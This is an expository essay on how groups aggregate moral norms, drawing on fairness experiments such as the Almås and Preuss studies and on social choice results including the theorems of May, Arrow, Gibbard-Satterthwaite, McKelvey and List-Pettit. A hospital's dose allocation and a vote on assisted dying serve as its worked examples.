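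Many of the unclassified students were what Preuss and colleagues call weak meritocrats. They redistributed more when the gap came from luck than when it came from performance, but still let the lucky worker keep more than the unlucky one. Such a student might leave the winner $4 after a coin flip and $5 after a contest. Whether the students as a whole have a majority norm depends on how one classifies the weak meritocrats.

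| Treatment of the unclassified 44.3% | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them separate | 9.9% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| Leave them out of the count | 17.7% | 40.7% | 41.6% |
| Count all of them as meritocrats | 9.9% | 67.0% | 23.2% |

The last row is an upper limit because only some of the group were weak meritocrats. Meritocrats would need about 62% of the unclassified students to reach half of the total.

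Whether any norm has a majority among these students depends on how one divides a scale of how much extra pay people allow for luck. Strict meritocrats allow none, weak meritocrats allow a little, and libertarians allow the full $6. Weak and strict meritocrats could reasonably be counted together, since they seem to differ only in degree. But libertarians are on the same scale, and if everyone on it counts as holding one norm, then about 90% of the students agree, including pairs who would divide the lottery winner's money in completely different ways.

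The cutoff also affects the worldwide figures. The 2022 rule puts everyone in one of the three groups, because it counts anyone who accepts any gap from luck as a libertarian. A weak meritocrat who chose $4.50 and $1.50 in the luck treatment would be grouped with people who left the winner everything. The earlier study of Americans and Norwegians estimated that 87% fitted one of the three views and left the rest unclassified.

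MBA students are not typical. They accepted more inequality than Americans in general, and Preuss and colleagues note that the share of students left unclassified is much larger than in national samples. The students' finer choices may explain part of that difference, but middle positions are common in other studies too. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that most respondents held intermediate views of fairness rather than strictly egalitarian or libertarian ones. It also found that high stakes made little difference to the measurements, which is reassuring for surveys that cannot pay out on every answer.

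Other people combine principles of different kinds. *Who Should Pay for Climate Change?* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes an experiment by Davide Pace and Johanna Kober in which 1,126 people in Britain judged how countries should share the costs of climate change. More than 80% balanced several principles, such as making polluters pay and making rich countries pay. They also gave current emissions more weight when the money was for cutting emissions than when it was for adapting to a warmer climate.

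A mixture of principles is still a norm if it rates every available action. Two people who both care about pollution and wealth can weigh them differently and reach different verdicts, so a population that mixes principles may have many more norms than principles. Classifying each person by their strongest principle would hide most of this variety.

### Leaving the money alone

A spectator who leaves the winner with all $6 may think the result is fair or may prefer not to interfere. The experiment records the same choice either way, and in the luck treatment it counts the spectator as a libertarian.

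This problem is most serious for China, which has the largest libertarian share. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suggest that people in China are more reluctant to make an active choice when real money is involved. They tested students at elite universities in China and France, and varied how the money was divided at the start. The Chinese students left the division alone more often, both when it was very unequal and when it was fairly equal. This fits a reluctance to choose, but a sincere libertarian would also leave every starting division alone.

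Survey evidence distinguishes better between the two explanations. *Inequality acceptance in China*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that people in China rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Somebody who thinks both kinds of inequality are fair should not see such a large difference. Chinese respondents also supported government redistribution about as much as Germans and considerably more than Americans. In another account of survey research in China, Science Norway reports that 20% of respondents were libertarians, meaning that they thought the government should not redistribute income at all. This figure can't be compared directly with the 71% who were libertarians in the experiment, because the two percentages don't measure the same view.

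However, Chinese tolerance of luck extends even to children's rewards. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to share out a reward that one of two children had received. The Norwegians were far more likely to equalise the children's earnings. The gap between the countries is real, but reluctance to interfere could produce it here as well. Tungodden adds that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning.

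The absence of a worldwide majority is more secure against inertia than the libertarian majority in China. If 22% of Chinese respondents would have left any division alone whatever its cause, sincere libertarians would make up less than half of the Chinese sample, and 22% doesn't seem far-fetched. Worldwide, more than 26% of respondents would have to be like this before meritocrats became a majority of the rest, and only about 11% of the whole sample would then be sincere libertarians.

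### How many norms people see around them

Almås and colleagues decided in advance to look for three norms, so they could not have found a fourth or fifth. The Norm-Drawing Task of Panizza and colleagues does not fix the norms in advance. Participants mark out the norms they believe other people hold, and in simple money-sharing games they drew four to five on average.

This number is an average per participant, so the population could hold more norms if participants noticed different ones, or fewer if some participants were mistaken. It also includes near-duplicates and norms that a participant thought were rare. Still, when people were free to describe the moral opinions around them, they usually saw multiple norms rather than one norm and a few deviants, even in a game where the only decision was how to share some money.

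Participants who saw several norms also punished others more mildly, perhaps because they thought a person who kept most of the money might be following a different norm. Someone who sees only one norm has to regard the same act as a violation.

The later study of American politics covered seven issues and had 996 respondents. Panizza and colleagues found variety within the Democratic and Republican parties as well as between them, so treating a divided country as two groups with one norm each can be misleading.

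### Agreement

People agree about more than these divisions suggest. Tungodden reports that people all over the world accept inequality much more when the better performer gets more. In the Swiss medical survey, doctors and lay people both disliked lotteries. Rutar reports that in most of the 60 countries, the most common attitude was that existing inequality is unfair and that the government should reduce it. Bechert and Osberg (2026) describe egalitarian majorities and inegalitarian minorities within countries in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, a study of beliefs about fair pay.

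These findings are compatible with the lack of a majority norm. A person can want smaller pay gaps without wanting equal pay, so an "egalitarian" majority on the first question may include many meritocrats. Almås and colleagues found that people worldwide believe luck creates more inequality than merit does. Egalitarians and meritocrats who believe this can support the same tax for different reasons, and the two groups together outnumber libertarians by almost two to one.

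Conversely, people with the same norm can end up on opposite sides. Folkestad (2026), in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, reports Cappelen and Tungodden's argument that people who share the meritocratic ideal can still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept. They may, for example, disagree about the facts. A meritocrat who thinks the rich worked for their money will vote differently on the same tax from one who thinks they inherited it.

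Meritocrats can look like egalitarians when they don't know why one person earned more than another. *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* found that most meritocrats divided money more equally when they were uncertain what had caused a gap in earnings. In the experiments on three fairness views, spectators knew the cause, so this could not distort the share of people counted as holding each view. Outside the laboratory the cause is usually unclear, so counting norms by watching how people divide money would overestimate the number of egalitarians.

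## How the voting rule decides which norm wins

If the hundred people had only L and N to choose between, May's theorem would give them good reason to go with the majority. In the theorem, a vote for L counts as 1 and a vote for N as −1. A rule f takes the votes v₁, …, v₁₀₀ and returns 1 if L wins, −1 if N wins and 0 for a tie. Two of May's four conditions on f are universal domain (it handles every combination of votes) and anonymity (it treats all voters alike). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the other two more formally.

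- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too, so f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for L, and some people switch from N to L while nobody else changes, L wins.

For a hundred people, the proof that only majority rule meets all four conditions is short. By anonymity, only the number of votes for each norm matters. Suppose the votes split 50–50. If everyone switches sides, the result must reverse by neutrality, but it must also stay the same because the split is still 50–50. The result must therefore be a tie. If one N voter switches to L from this tie, L leads 51 to 49 and wins by positive responsiveness. L wins with any larger majority for the same reason, and by neutrality, the same is true of N.

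When the options are moral norms, neutrality is probably the condition people will dispute most. A group that requires a two-thirds vote to abandon its current practice violates it, and so does a jury that presumes innocence. Somebody who thinks one of the two norms violates patients' rights may well want it to need more than 51 votes. People can also dispute anonymity, because those waiting for the dose have more at stake than the rest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces the greatest total utility. But their argument assumes that votes report the voters' interests, which may not be true when people vote on which norm is right.

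### Adding a third norm

Here are two profiles for all three norms, with the same first choices as before. (The lower choices differ from those in the earlier examples.)

| People | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | L, E, N | L, E, N |
| 35 | N, E, L | N, L, E |
| 25 | E, N, L | E, N, L |

The only difference is that N's supporters put E second in profile A and L second in profile B.

Four voting rules give the following results. A runoff holds a second vote between the two norms with the most first choices. The Borda count gives a norm one point for every norm a voter ranks below it, so with three norms a first choice is worth two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. Some versions award three, two and one instead, which adds 100 points to each norm's total and leaves their order the same.

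| Rule | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | L (40, against N 35 and E 25) | L (the same) |
| Runoff | N (60 to 40 over L) | N (the same) |
| Borda count | E (125, against N 95 and L 80) | L (115, against N 95 and E 90) |
| Two-way votes | E (60 to 40 over L, 65 to 35 over N) | none |

In profile A, each norm wins under at least one rule. Plurality ranks the norms L, N, E, and two-way votes rank them in the reverse order. Sixty people put L last, but plurality doesn't count last choices. Anyone who knows the rankings and chooses the rule in effect chooses the norm.

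In profile B, L beats E by 75 to 25, E beats N by 65 to 35, and N beats L by 60 to 40. This is a majority cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

### Arrow's theorem

Each of these rules has an obvious fault. If the faults are violations of the following five conditions, Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can avoid them all. Here x Rᵢ y means person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means i ranks x strictly higher. R and P without a subscript stand for the group's ranking, which the rule f produces from the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ).

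| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles any combination of rankings | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
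| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y | If each Rᵢ agrees with Rᵢ* on x and y, then R agrees with R* on x and y |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no d such that x P_d y always implies x P y |

No rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Two-way majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails in profile B. The Borda count fails independence. Each person ranks N and L in the same order in both profiles, and sixty people prefer N, yet the Borda count puts N ahead by 95 to 80 in profile A and L ahead by 115 to 95 in profile B.

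One way to prove the theorem is to show that if the whole group has the power to decide the ranking, some single person must have it too. A set of people is decisive if, for any x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the others think. By weak Pareto, all hundred people together form a decisive set.

Now suppose that a smaller set is decisive, say the 65 people who support L or E. In profile B, all 65 rank E above N, so the group must too. If the group ranks L level with or above E, it also ranks L above N, which only the 40 wanted and the other 60 opposed. If it ranks L below E, it sides with the 25 against the other 75. In either case, part of the decisive set has won on one pair against everybody else.

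Independence means that the group's ranking of a pair cannot depend on where people put the third norm, so the same people win whenever opinion on that pair divides in the same way. They can also win on other pairs. Suppose the 40 can get L above N against everyone else. Now let them rank L, N, E, while everyone else puts N above both L and E. The group then ranks L above N because the 40 do, and N above E because everyone does. So it ranks L above E, however the other sixty rank those two. Repeating this step shows that the 40 can decide every pair by themselves. Applying the same argument to the 40 gives a smaller group that can do the same, and repeating it eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

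### What each condition is worth

A group could give up unrestricted domain and use majority voting only where cycles can't arise. Profile A is such a case because nobody ranks E last, so Black's median result applies. But the group has to choose its rule before it knows the rankings, which was Arrow's reason for requiring unrestricted domain. He accepted that a group can do without the requirement when people's preferences are predictable enough. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, the rule need not provide for someone who wants a smaller slice. Moral views seem harder to predict. The group might also refuse to count certain rankings, such as any that favours allocation by race, but a reasonable person could hold any of the rankings in profile B.

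Relaxing social ordering is of limited help. Suppose the group can tie x with y, and y with z, while ranking x above z. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if Arrow's other conditions hold, this permits only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some set of people get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can stop the group from ranking an option above one they prefer. If the set is all one hundred people, L, N and E tie in both profiles, so the hospital still doesn't know what to do with its dose. If the set is smaller, only its members' moral views carry a veto.

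Weak Pareto seems to be the condition people would least want to drop. Dropping it allows, among other rules, a fixed ranking that ignores the votes. Such a ranking is absurd as a voting method, but it is roughly what people want when they say the group should simply do what is right.

Amartya Sen found a different problem with weak Pareto, which arises because people have preferences about each other's private lives. In his example, Lewd and Prude are deciding who, if anyone, should read a controversial novel. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. If each has the final say over his own reading, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men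 prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. No rule that handles every profile can therefore both follow all unanimous preferences and give even two people one protected choice each. This gives a group with strong moral opinions about other people's conduct a real reason to doubt weak Pareto.

Most practical voting methods give up independence. One argument for keeping it is that a group's choice between two norms shouldn't depend on opinions about a third. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that calling the third option "irrelevant" is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the 2000 US election. When comparing Al Gore and George W. Bush, it seems right to ignore voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln, but independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader,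 who was on the ballot. Similarly, if N's supporters rank E between N and L, that ranking may be evidence of how bad they think L is.

However, under rules that use this information, adding norms to the list can change the winner, even if the new norms differ only in degree from one already there. Suppose L's supporters in profile A nominate three versions of L, with minimum gains of one, three and five years, and everybody ranks the three next to each other in that order. With five options, a first choice is worth four Borda points. The one-year version of L now wins with 280 points, against 245 for E and 215 for N, although nobody has changed how they rank L, N and E.

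The Borda count also rewards misreporting. In profile B it picks L with 115 points. If E's 25 supporters all claimed to prefer N to E, N would win with 120 points, a result they all prefer. Borda is said to have answered such objections by saying that he had designed his method for honest people. But Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that any rule that has at least three possible winners and picks exactly one for every profile is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a person for misreporting. People may be more reluctant to lie about their moral convictions than about their tastes, but someone who believes that the wrong norm will lead to deaths has a strong motive to lie.

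### Comparing strengths of conviction

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it leaves out how strongly people hold their views. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that some rules satisfy suitably restated versions of all five conditions if strengths are comparable between people, but that the impossibility remains if each person's strengths are measurable only on that person's own scale.

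Suppose everyone in profile A scores their favourite norm 10, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0. L wins with 400 points, against 375 for N and 325 for E. If everyone scores their second choice 5 instead, E wins with 625. Each person can report how close their second choice is to their first without knowing anything about anyone else. But if N's supporters double their original scores, so that each gives N 20, and everyone else keeps theirs, N wins with 725. N's supporters may care twice as much as everyone else, or they may just use larger numbers, and we can't tell which from their scores alone.

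Everyone could score the norms on the same scale, from 0 for their worst to 10 for their best. This prevents anyone from gaining by using large numbers, but it assumes that a person who slightly prefers L to N has as much at stake as one who would resign over the difference. Absolute rules are also hard to score, because a finite score understates them and an infinite one would override everyone else.

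Comparing the effects on patients, for example in years of life, would be easier. But years of life are L's measure of what matters, so N's supporters would object that the group had settled the dispute by choosing the unit. The same objection seems likely for any unit that is basic to one side's norm.

Even if we could compare the strength of people's convictions, it isn't clear that stronger ones should count for more. A utilitarian adds up welfare to measure how well people's lives go, but most of the hundred are expressing a view about how the hospital should treat other people, and holding that view passionately doesn't make it more likely to be true. Adding up convictions would also give fanatics more influence. Ignoring their strength, however, lets 51 people with a mild opinion overrule 49 who think the decision monstrous. That seems to me a reason to protect minorities from certain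 decisions, rather than to give them extra votes on which norm is right.

Grading norms requires less of people than scoring them numerically. Suppose people can call each norm "right", "acceptable" or "wrong", and the group ranks the norms by their median grade. Suppose also that everyone in profile A calls their first choice right, the 75 people who put E second call it acceptable, and everyone calls the remaining norms wrong. E's median grade is "acceptable" and the other two get "wrong", so E wins. If those 75 people call E wrong as well, all three norms tie at "wrong". The rankings are the same in both cases, so the grades contain information that the rankings don't.

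Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that this extra information is enough to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, and Arrow acknowledged the possibility in a 2012 interview. The method depends on people meaning the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds for a grade can differ widely, grades provide no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Words like "wrong" may have a more widely shared meaning than a score of seven out of ten, but people who hold different norms may also disagree about how bad something must be to count as wrong.

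### Options that differ in several ways

Instead of choosing a single norm, a hospital with 100 doses could let L govern some doses, N others and E the rest, which gives 5,151 possible divisions if it uses every dose. If each camp cares only about how many doses follow its own norm, every division loses to another one, because any two camps form a majority and two camps can always take doses from the third and share them.

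Now suppose one of E's supporters chairs the meeting and decides what the group votes on. The hospital starts with a nearly equal division, and each proposal faces the winner of the previous vote.

| Proposal | L | N | E | Unused | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 65 (L and E) |
| Second | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 60 (N and E) |
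| Third | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 65 (L and E) |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 98 | 0 | 60 (N and E) |
| Fifth | 1 | 3 | 0 | 96 | 75 (L and N) |

E has the fewest supporters, but after four majority votes it governs 98 doses. A chair who wanted to cause trouble could then add the fifth proposal, which would also win a majority even though it leaves every camp worse off than at the start.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that such paths are normal when options differ in more than one dimension. Starting from almost any option, a series of majority votes can reach almost any other, including options that everyone ranks below an available alternative. His proof assumes that preferences are continuous and that no two people have locally identical preferences, so treating preferences within each camp as identical is a simplification here.

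The exceptions require an unbeaten option, and Charles Plott showed in 1967 that the conditions for one are restrictive. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, state the result for an odd number of voters who each have a favourite point on a plane and prefer options closer to it. In this case, an option is unbeaten if and only if it lies on every median line, meaning every line with no more than half of the favourite points on either side.

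If three people's favourites form a triangle, each side is a median line. The three sides have no point in common, so every option loses to some other option. If the three favourites lie on one straight line, every median line passes through the middle one, which is consistent with Black's result. Five people can have an unbeaten option if one favourite is in the centre and the other four form opposite pairs around it, but moving one of those four slightly to the side leaves no option unbeaten.

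With an even number of voters, a group may also have trouble reaching an unbeaten option when one exists. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) describes an earlier result that, under certain conditions, at least one other option exists from which no majority would gain by moving directly to the unbeaten one.

### How much power the chair has

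The chair in the example knows everyone's preferences, can make as many proposals as necessary, and faces people who consider only the current vote. Feld and colleagues note that real procedures often remove some of these advantages. Under Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, for example, the existing policy normally enters the voting last. The proposal to give E 98 doses would then have to beat the original division, and would lose by 75 to 25. This protection is only partial, because the chair could still get 66 doses for E by offering N 34, one more than N started with.

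Feld and colleagues also measure how far a group is from having an unbeaten option, using the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. When the yolk is small, moving the group away from the centre takes a long or erratic series of proposals, while moving it towards the centre is much easier. They conclude that plausible voting procedures will usually end near the centre, even though McKelvey's theorem shows that a series of votes can lead almost anywhere.

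One might expect far-sighted voters to stop the chair. Earlier research supported this for agendas that the chair fixes in advance, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, show that the protection can disappear if the chair chooses each proposal after seeing the last result. In their example there are four policies, and the chair ranks them w, x, y, z. The three voters have these rankings:

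- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

The existing policy is z, and the chair has three rounds. All three voters prefer z to w, yet the group ends up with w. The chair first proposes y. The voters can work out that accepting y will lead to x in the second round and w in the third, and that rejecting y won't preserve z, because the chair will use the two remaining rounds to get y and then x. They are therefore choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they accept y.

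The result holds only if there are enough rounds, the deadline is known, and, until the chair's favourite is in place, the chair can always find a change that both the chair and a majority want. Dividing a fixed sum among several people meets the last condition. If the group could reopen the question indefinitely, the chair would have much less power. A group worried about its chair might therefore do better to let others make proposals, or to allow reconsideration, than to rely on its members' foresight.

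### Is there a will of the people?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that voting doesn't reveal anything that the people, as a body, want. Populism, as he defined it, includes the view that what the people want ought to be policy, and he argued that this demand is therefore empty. In a passage that *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes, he compares the people to those who "speak in meaningless tongues".

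*Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* quotes the part of Riker's case that concerns manipulation, his claim that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones", and objects that he treats a hypothetical possibility as if it were reality. Mackie makes the factual case against Riker at length, and *Can Populism Be Defended?* finds Mackie's evidence powerful but his theoretical argument less convincing. Even if manipulation were common, Riker's conclusion wouldn't follow. If some thermometers in a hospital are faulty and nobody knows which, the staff should trust all the readings less, but they shouldn't conclude that the patients have no temperature.

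Riker's better argument is that reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. In profile A, however, the rules measure different things. L has the most first choices, and E beats each of the other norms in a two-way vote. Both statements are true whichever rule the group adopts. Profile A does undermine the assumption that "what the people want" has one obvious meaning, so a populist has to say which of these facts should determine policy.

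In profile B, a populist who defines the popular will as "whichever norm beats all the others" has a more serious problem, because no norm does. On that definition, Riker is right that the popular will is empty. But the hundred people's views can still support some conclusions. Suppose we add a fourth norm, under which the hospital sells the dose to the highest bidder, and everyone ranks it last. It loses to each of the others by 100 to 0, so the group rejects it, even though the cycle among L, N and E leaves all three of those norms defensible.

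McKelvey showed that when options differ in several dimensions, the cycle generally includes almost all of them, so it does little to narrow the choice. Unanimous preferences can still exclude some options. All three camps prefer the original division to leaving 96 doses unused, so nobody could defend leaving them unused by appealing to what the camps want.

Ingham adds that Riker's argument, if it worked, would also damage the kind of democracy Riker preferred, in which it is enough that voters can remove officials from office. Ingham imagines an election in which a challenger who wins a majority takes office only if a hundred dice all land on six. Voters can remove the incumbent, but the chance is so small that the incumbent has no reason to care what they think. The natural objection is that this official can ignore what citizens want, but Riker has given up the idea on which that objection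 depends. Riker could require that a majority always be able to remove an official, but Ingham replies that this does little good if every candidate comes from the same privileged class and would adopt the same unpopular policies.

Several answers are defensible, but some are better than others. In profile A, E has a stronger claim than L to be the group's choice because majorities prefer E to each alternative and nobody ranks it last, while 60 people rank L last. This only shows how E compares with the alternatives, though, and 75 of the 100 people may still think that drawing lots is wrong.

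## Majorities on principles that contradict majorities on conclusions

In the cases so far, people have voted on whole norms. A group can instead vote on separate moral principles and build its position from the ones that pass. This can go wrong even when every principle has a large majority.

Suppose ninety people must decide whether doctors may help a patient to die. They agree that the answer depends on two principles:

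- P, the patient principle: competent adults may choose the time of their death.
- D, the doctor principle: doctors may carry out whatever a patient may rightly choose.

If both principles are true, doctors may assist. Everyone also accepts that if either is false, doctors may not. (Real people might dispute this. Somebody could reject P and still support assistance out of mercy.)

| People | P | D | Doctors may assist |
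|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 | yes | no | no |
| 30 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (60) | yes (60) | no (60) |

The majority views contradict each other even though nobody has reasoned badly. Sixty people accept P and sixty accept D, but only thirty accept both.

If a share p of the group accepts P and a share d accepts D, at least p + d − 1 must accept both. With two thirds for each principle, anything from one third to two thirds of the group could support assistance, so we can't infer the majority's view on assistance from a poll on the principles alone. A majority for the conclusion is guaranteed only if p + d exceeds 1.5, for example when more than 75% accept each principle. With five equally popular principles, the same guarantee requires more than 90% support for each.

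### From contract law to groups in general

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces versions of this problem to the mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Modern work on it began in 1986 with the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who called it the doctrinal paradox. In their standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only that the contract was valid, and one only that there was a breach. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each point, since each has a two-to-one majority, but not if they vote directly on liability, since only one judge accepts both points.

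The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that the problem doesn't depend on legal doctrine. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) named it the "discursive dilemma" because it can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and every way of avoiding it has a drawback. The gap between reasons and conclusion can also be wider than in the assisted dying case. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-thirds majority but nobody supports the sacrifice.

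### List and Pettit's theorem

Other rules besides majority voting fail here. List and Pettit assume that each person's judgments are complete (the person accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the person accepts every listed statement that follows from others they accept). They ask whether a rule can produce collective judgments with the same properties while meeting three conditions. As in May's theorem, the rule must handle every combination of such judgments (universal domain) and treat everyone alike (anonymity). In addition, whether the group accepts a statement must depend only on which people accept it, and in the same way for every statement (systematicity).

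They prove that no rule can do this for two or more people if the list contains two independent statements, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

The assisted dying case contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat equally popular statements alike. P, D, and "P and D are not both true" each have sixty supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and D are both true", which implies P, a statement it hasn't accepted.

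For other odd-sized groups, List and Pettit start with three people who disagree in this way and add pairs in which one person accepts both principles and the other rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even-sized group, an even split on the conclusion is enough, because the group must then accept both the conclusion and its negation, or neither. The proof does not depend on a threshold of one half, so the theorem also covers rules that require two thirds, unanimity or only a minority.

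Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, because it makes the group treat a principle and a conclusion drawn from it in the same way. List and Pettit call it demanding. But weakening it doesn't help much. In 2007, Dietrich and List proved a similar result with a weaker condition called independence. The group's judgment on a statement still depends only on people's judgments on that statement, but the rule can differ between statements, so a group could require 50% support for P and 80% for D. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the group must also accept anything its members accept unanimously, the only rules left for lists like this one are dictatorships. Applied to statements such as "L is better than N", this result yields Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

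### Ways to reach a consistent position

The most direct solution is the premise-based procedure, in which the group votes on the principles and deduces the conclusion from them. P and D both pass by 60 to 30, so doctors may assist. The group has a reason for its decision, but that decision overrides sixty people on the question that matters most to patients. If the workers used this procedure, they would make a sacrifice that all three oppose.

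The procedure also rewards misreporting, a problem Moen discusses in *Collectivizing Public Reason*. The thirty people who accept only P can prevent assistance by pretending to reject P, which then fails by 60 to 30. If the thirty who accept only D do the same with D, the group officially rejects two principles that most of its members accept.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on whether doctors may assist, and the answer is no. People who care only about this outcome have no motive to misreport their views. But the procedure doesn't explain the decision. If assistance is wrong, at least one principle must be false, but a majority supports each principle and the vote doesn't show which to reject. Moen notes that the US Supreme Court votes on the outcome and then assigns one justice from the majority to write the justification, who may give reasons that no other justice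 holds. If someone who accepts only P wrote the group's explanation, the group would officially reject D even though sixty members accept it.

A third method is to take the statements in a fixed order and let earlier results constrain later ones. If the order is P, D, assistance, the result is the same as under the premise-based procedure. If it is P, assistance, D, the group accepts P, rejects assistance and must then reject D. If it is D, assistance, P, the group must reject P. In this example, the majority on the last statement is always overridden, although it is as large as the others. The method therefore needs a reason for the order that doesn't come from the votes. Courts have one when doctrine determines which questions come first. If the group just takes questions in the order they came up, its moral conclusions may depend on that order.

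The group could also choose the consistent position closest to what its members think. One common measure, the Hamming distance, counts the statements on which two sets of judgments differ. For each consistent position, the group adds up the distances to all ninety people's judgments, then picks the position with the lowest total.

| Possible position | From people who accept both | From people who accept only P | From people who accept only D | Total for all ninety |
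|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both principles, so assist | 0 | 2 | 2 | 120 |
| Only P, so don't assist | 2 | 0 | 2 | 120 |
| Only D, so don't assist | 2 | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| Neither, so don't assist | 3 | 1 | 1 | 150 |

This eliminates only the position that nobody holds. If one camp were slightly larger than the others, its whole position would win, so with these three camps the method amounts to a plurality vote.

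The group could break the tie by giving some statements more weight. If a disagreement about assistance counts double, allowing it scores 180 and loses to the two positions that forbid it and keep one principle, which tie at 150. If disagreements about the principles count double instead, allowing assistance wins with 180 against 210. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether doctors may assist. The method also violates independence, because a change in people's views on D can change the group's view of P.

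List and Pettit discuss other solutions, including a special majority. With three statements to settle, the group accepts a statement or its negation only if more than two thirds of its members do. This can't produce a contradiction, because fewer than a third of the members dissent from any accepted statement, so at least one member accepts everything the group accepts, and that member is consistent. In the assisted dying case, support is exactly two thirds each time, so the group reaches no view on any of the three statements. The existing law presumably stays in force, which favors the people who already supported it.

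Majority voting is also safe if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that the supporters of each statement are all on one side of its opponents. The person in the middle is then always on the winning side, as in Black's median result, so the majority judgments are as consistent as that person's own. Suppose the thirty people who accept only D instead rejected both principles. The line would run from those who accept both, through those who accept only P, to those who accept neither. Ninety is an even number, but the two people in the middle both accept only P, so the group would still have consistent judgments. It would accept P, reject D and reject assistance, each by 60 to 30.

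### Whole moral codes

Voting on separate questions can also frustrate a majority when the questions have no logical connection. Suppose the five members of a medical ethics committee have these views on which of three practices to allow. A permissive code allows all three, a restrictive code forbids all three, and each member prefers the code they agree with on more practices.

| Member | Kidney sales | Choosing a child's sex | Untested drugs | Preferred code |
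|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | permissive |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | permissive |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | permissive |
| 4 | no | no | no | restrictive |
| 5 | no | no | no | restrictive |
| Majority | no | no | no | permissive |

If the committee votes on the codes, the permissive code wins three to two, although a majority opposes it on every issue. This is Ostrogorski's paradox. If it votes issue by issue, it forbids everything, and members 1, 2 and 3 each lose two of the three votes. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Plus magazine illustrates it with a vote on decorating a house, tidying a garden and buying a TV, in which three people out of five lose on most of the questions.

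Voting issue by issue always produces the fewest total disagreements between members and the rules, because the larger side wins each vote. Here the restrictive code leaves six disagreements and the permissive code leaves nine. But the permissive code gives more members a set of rules they mostly agree with, which may matter more to people who have to live under all of them. Counting issues equally is a crude way to measure agreement, though, since Member 1 might care most about untested drugs and prefer the restrictive code.

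Another vote could overturn either result. Starting from the permissive code, the committee could ban the three practices one at a time, each by three votes to two, and then restore the permissive code by the same margin. A package that was a Condorcet winner could not be overturned this way, but *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) proves that determining whether one exists is co-NP-hard. A fast method that works in every case is therefore unlikely to exist.

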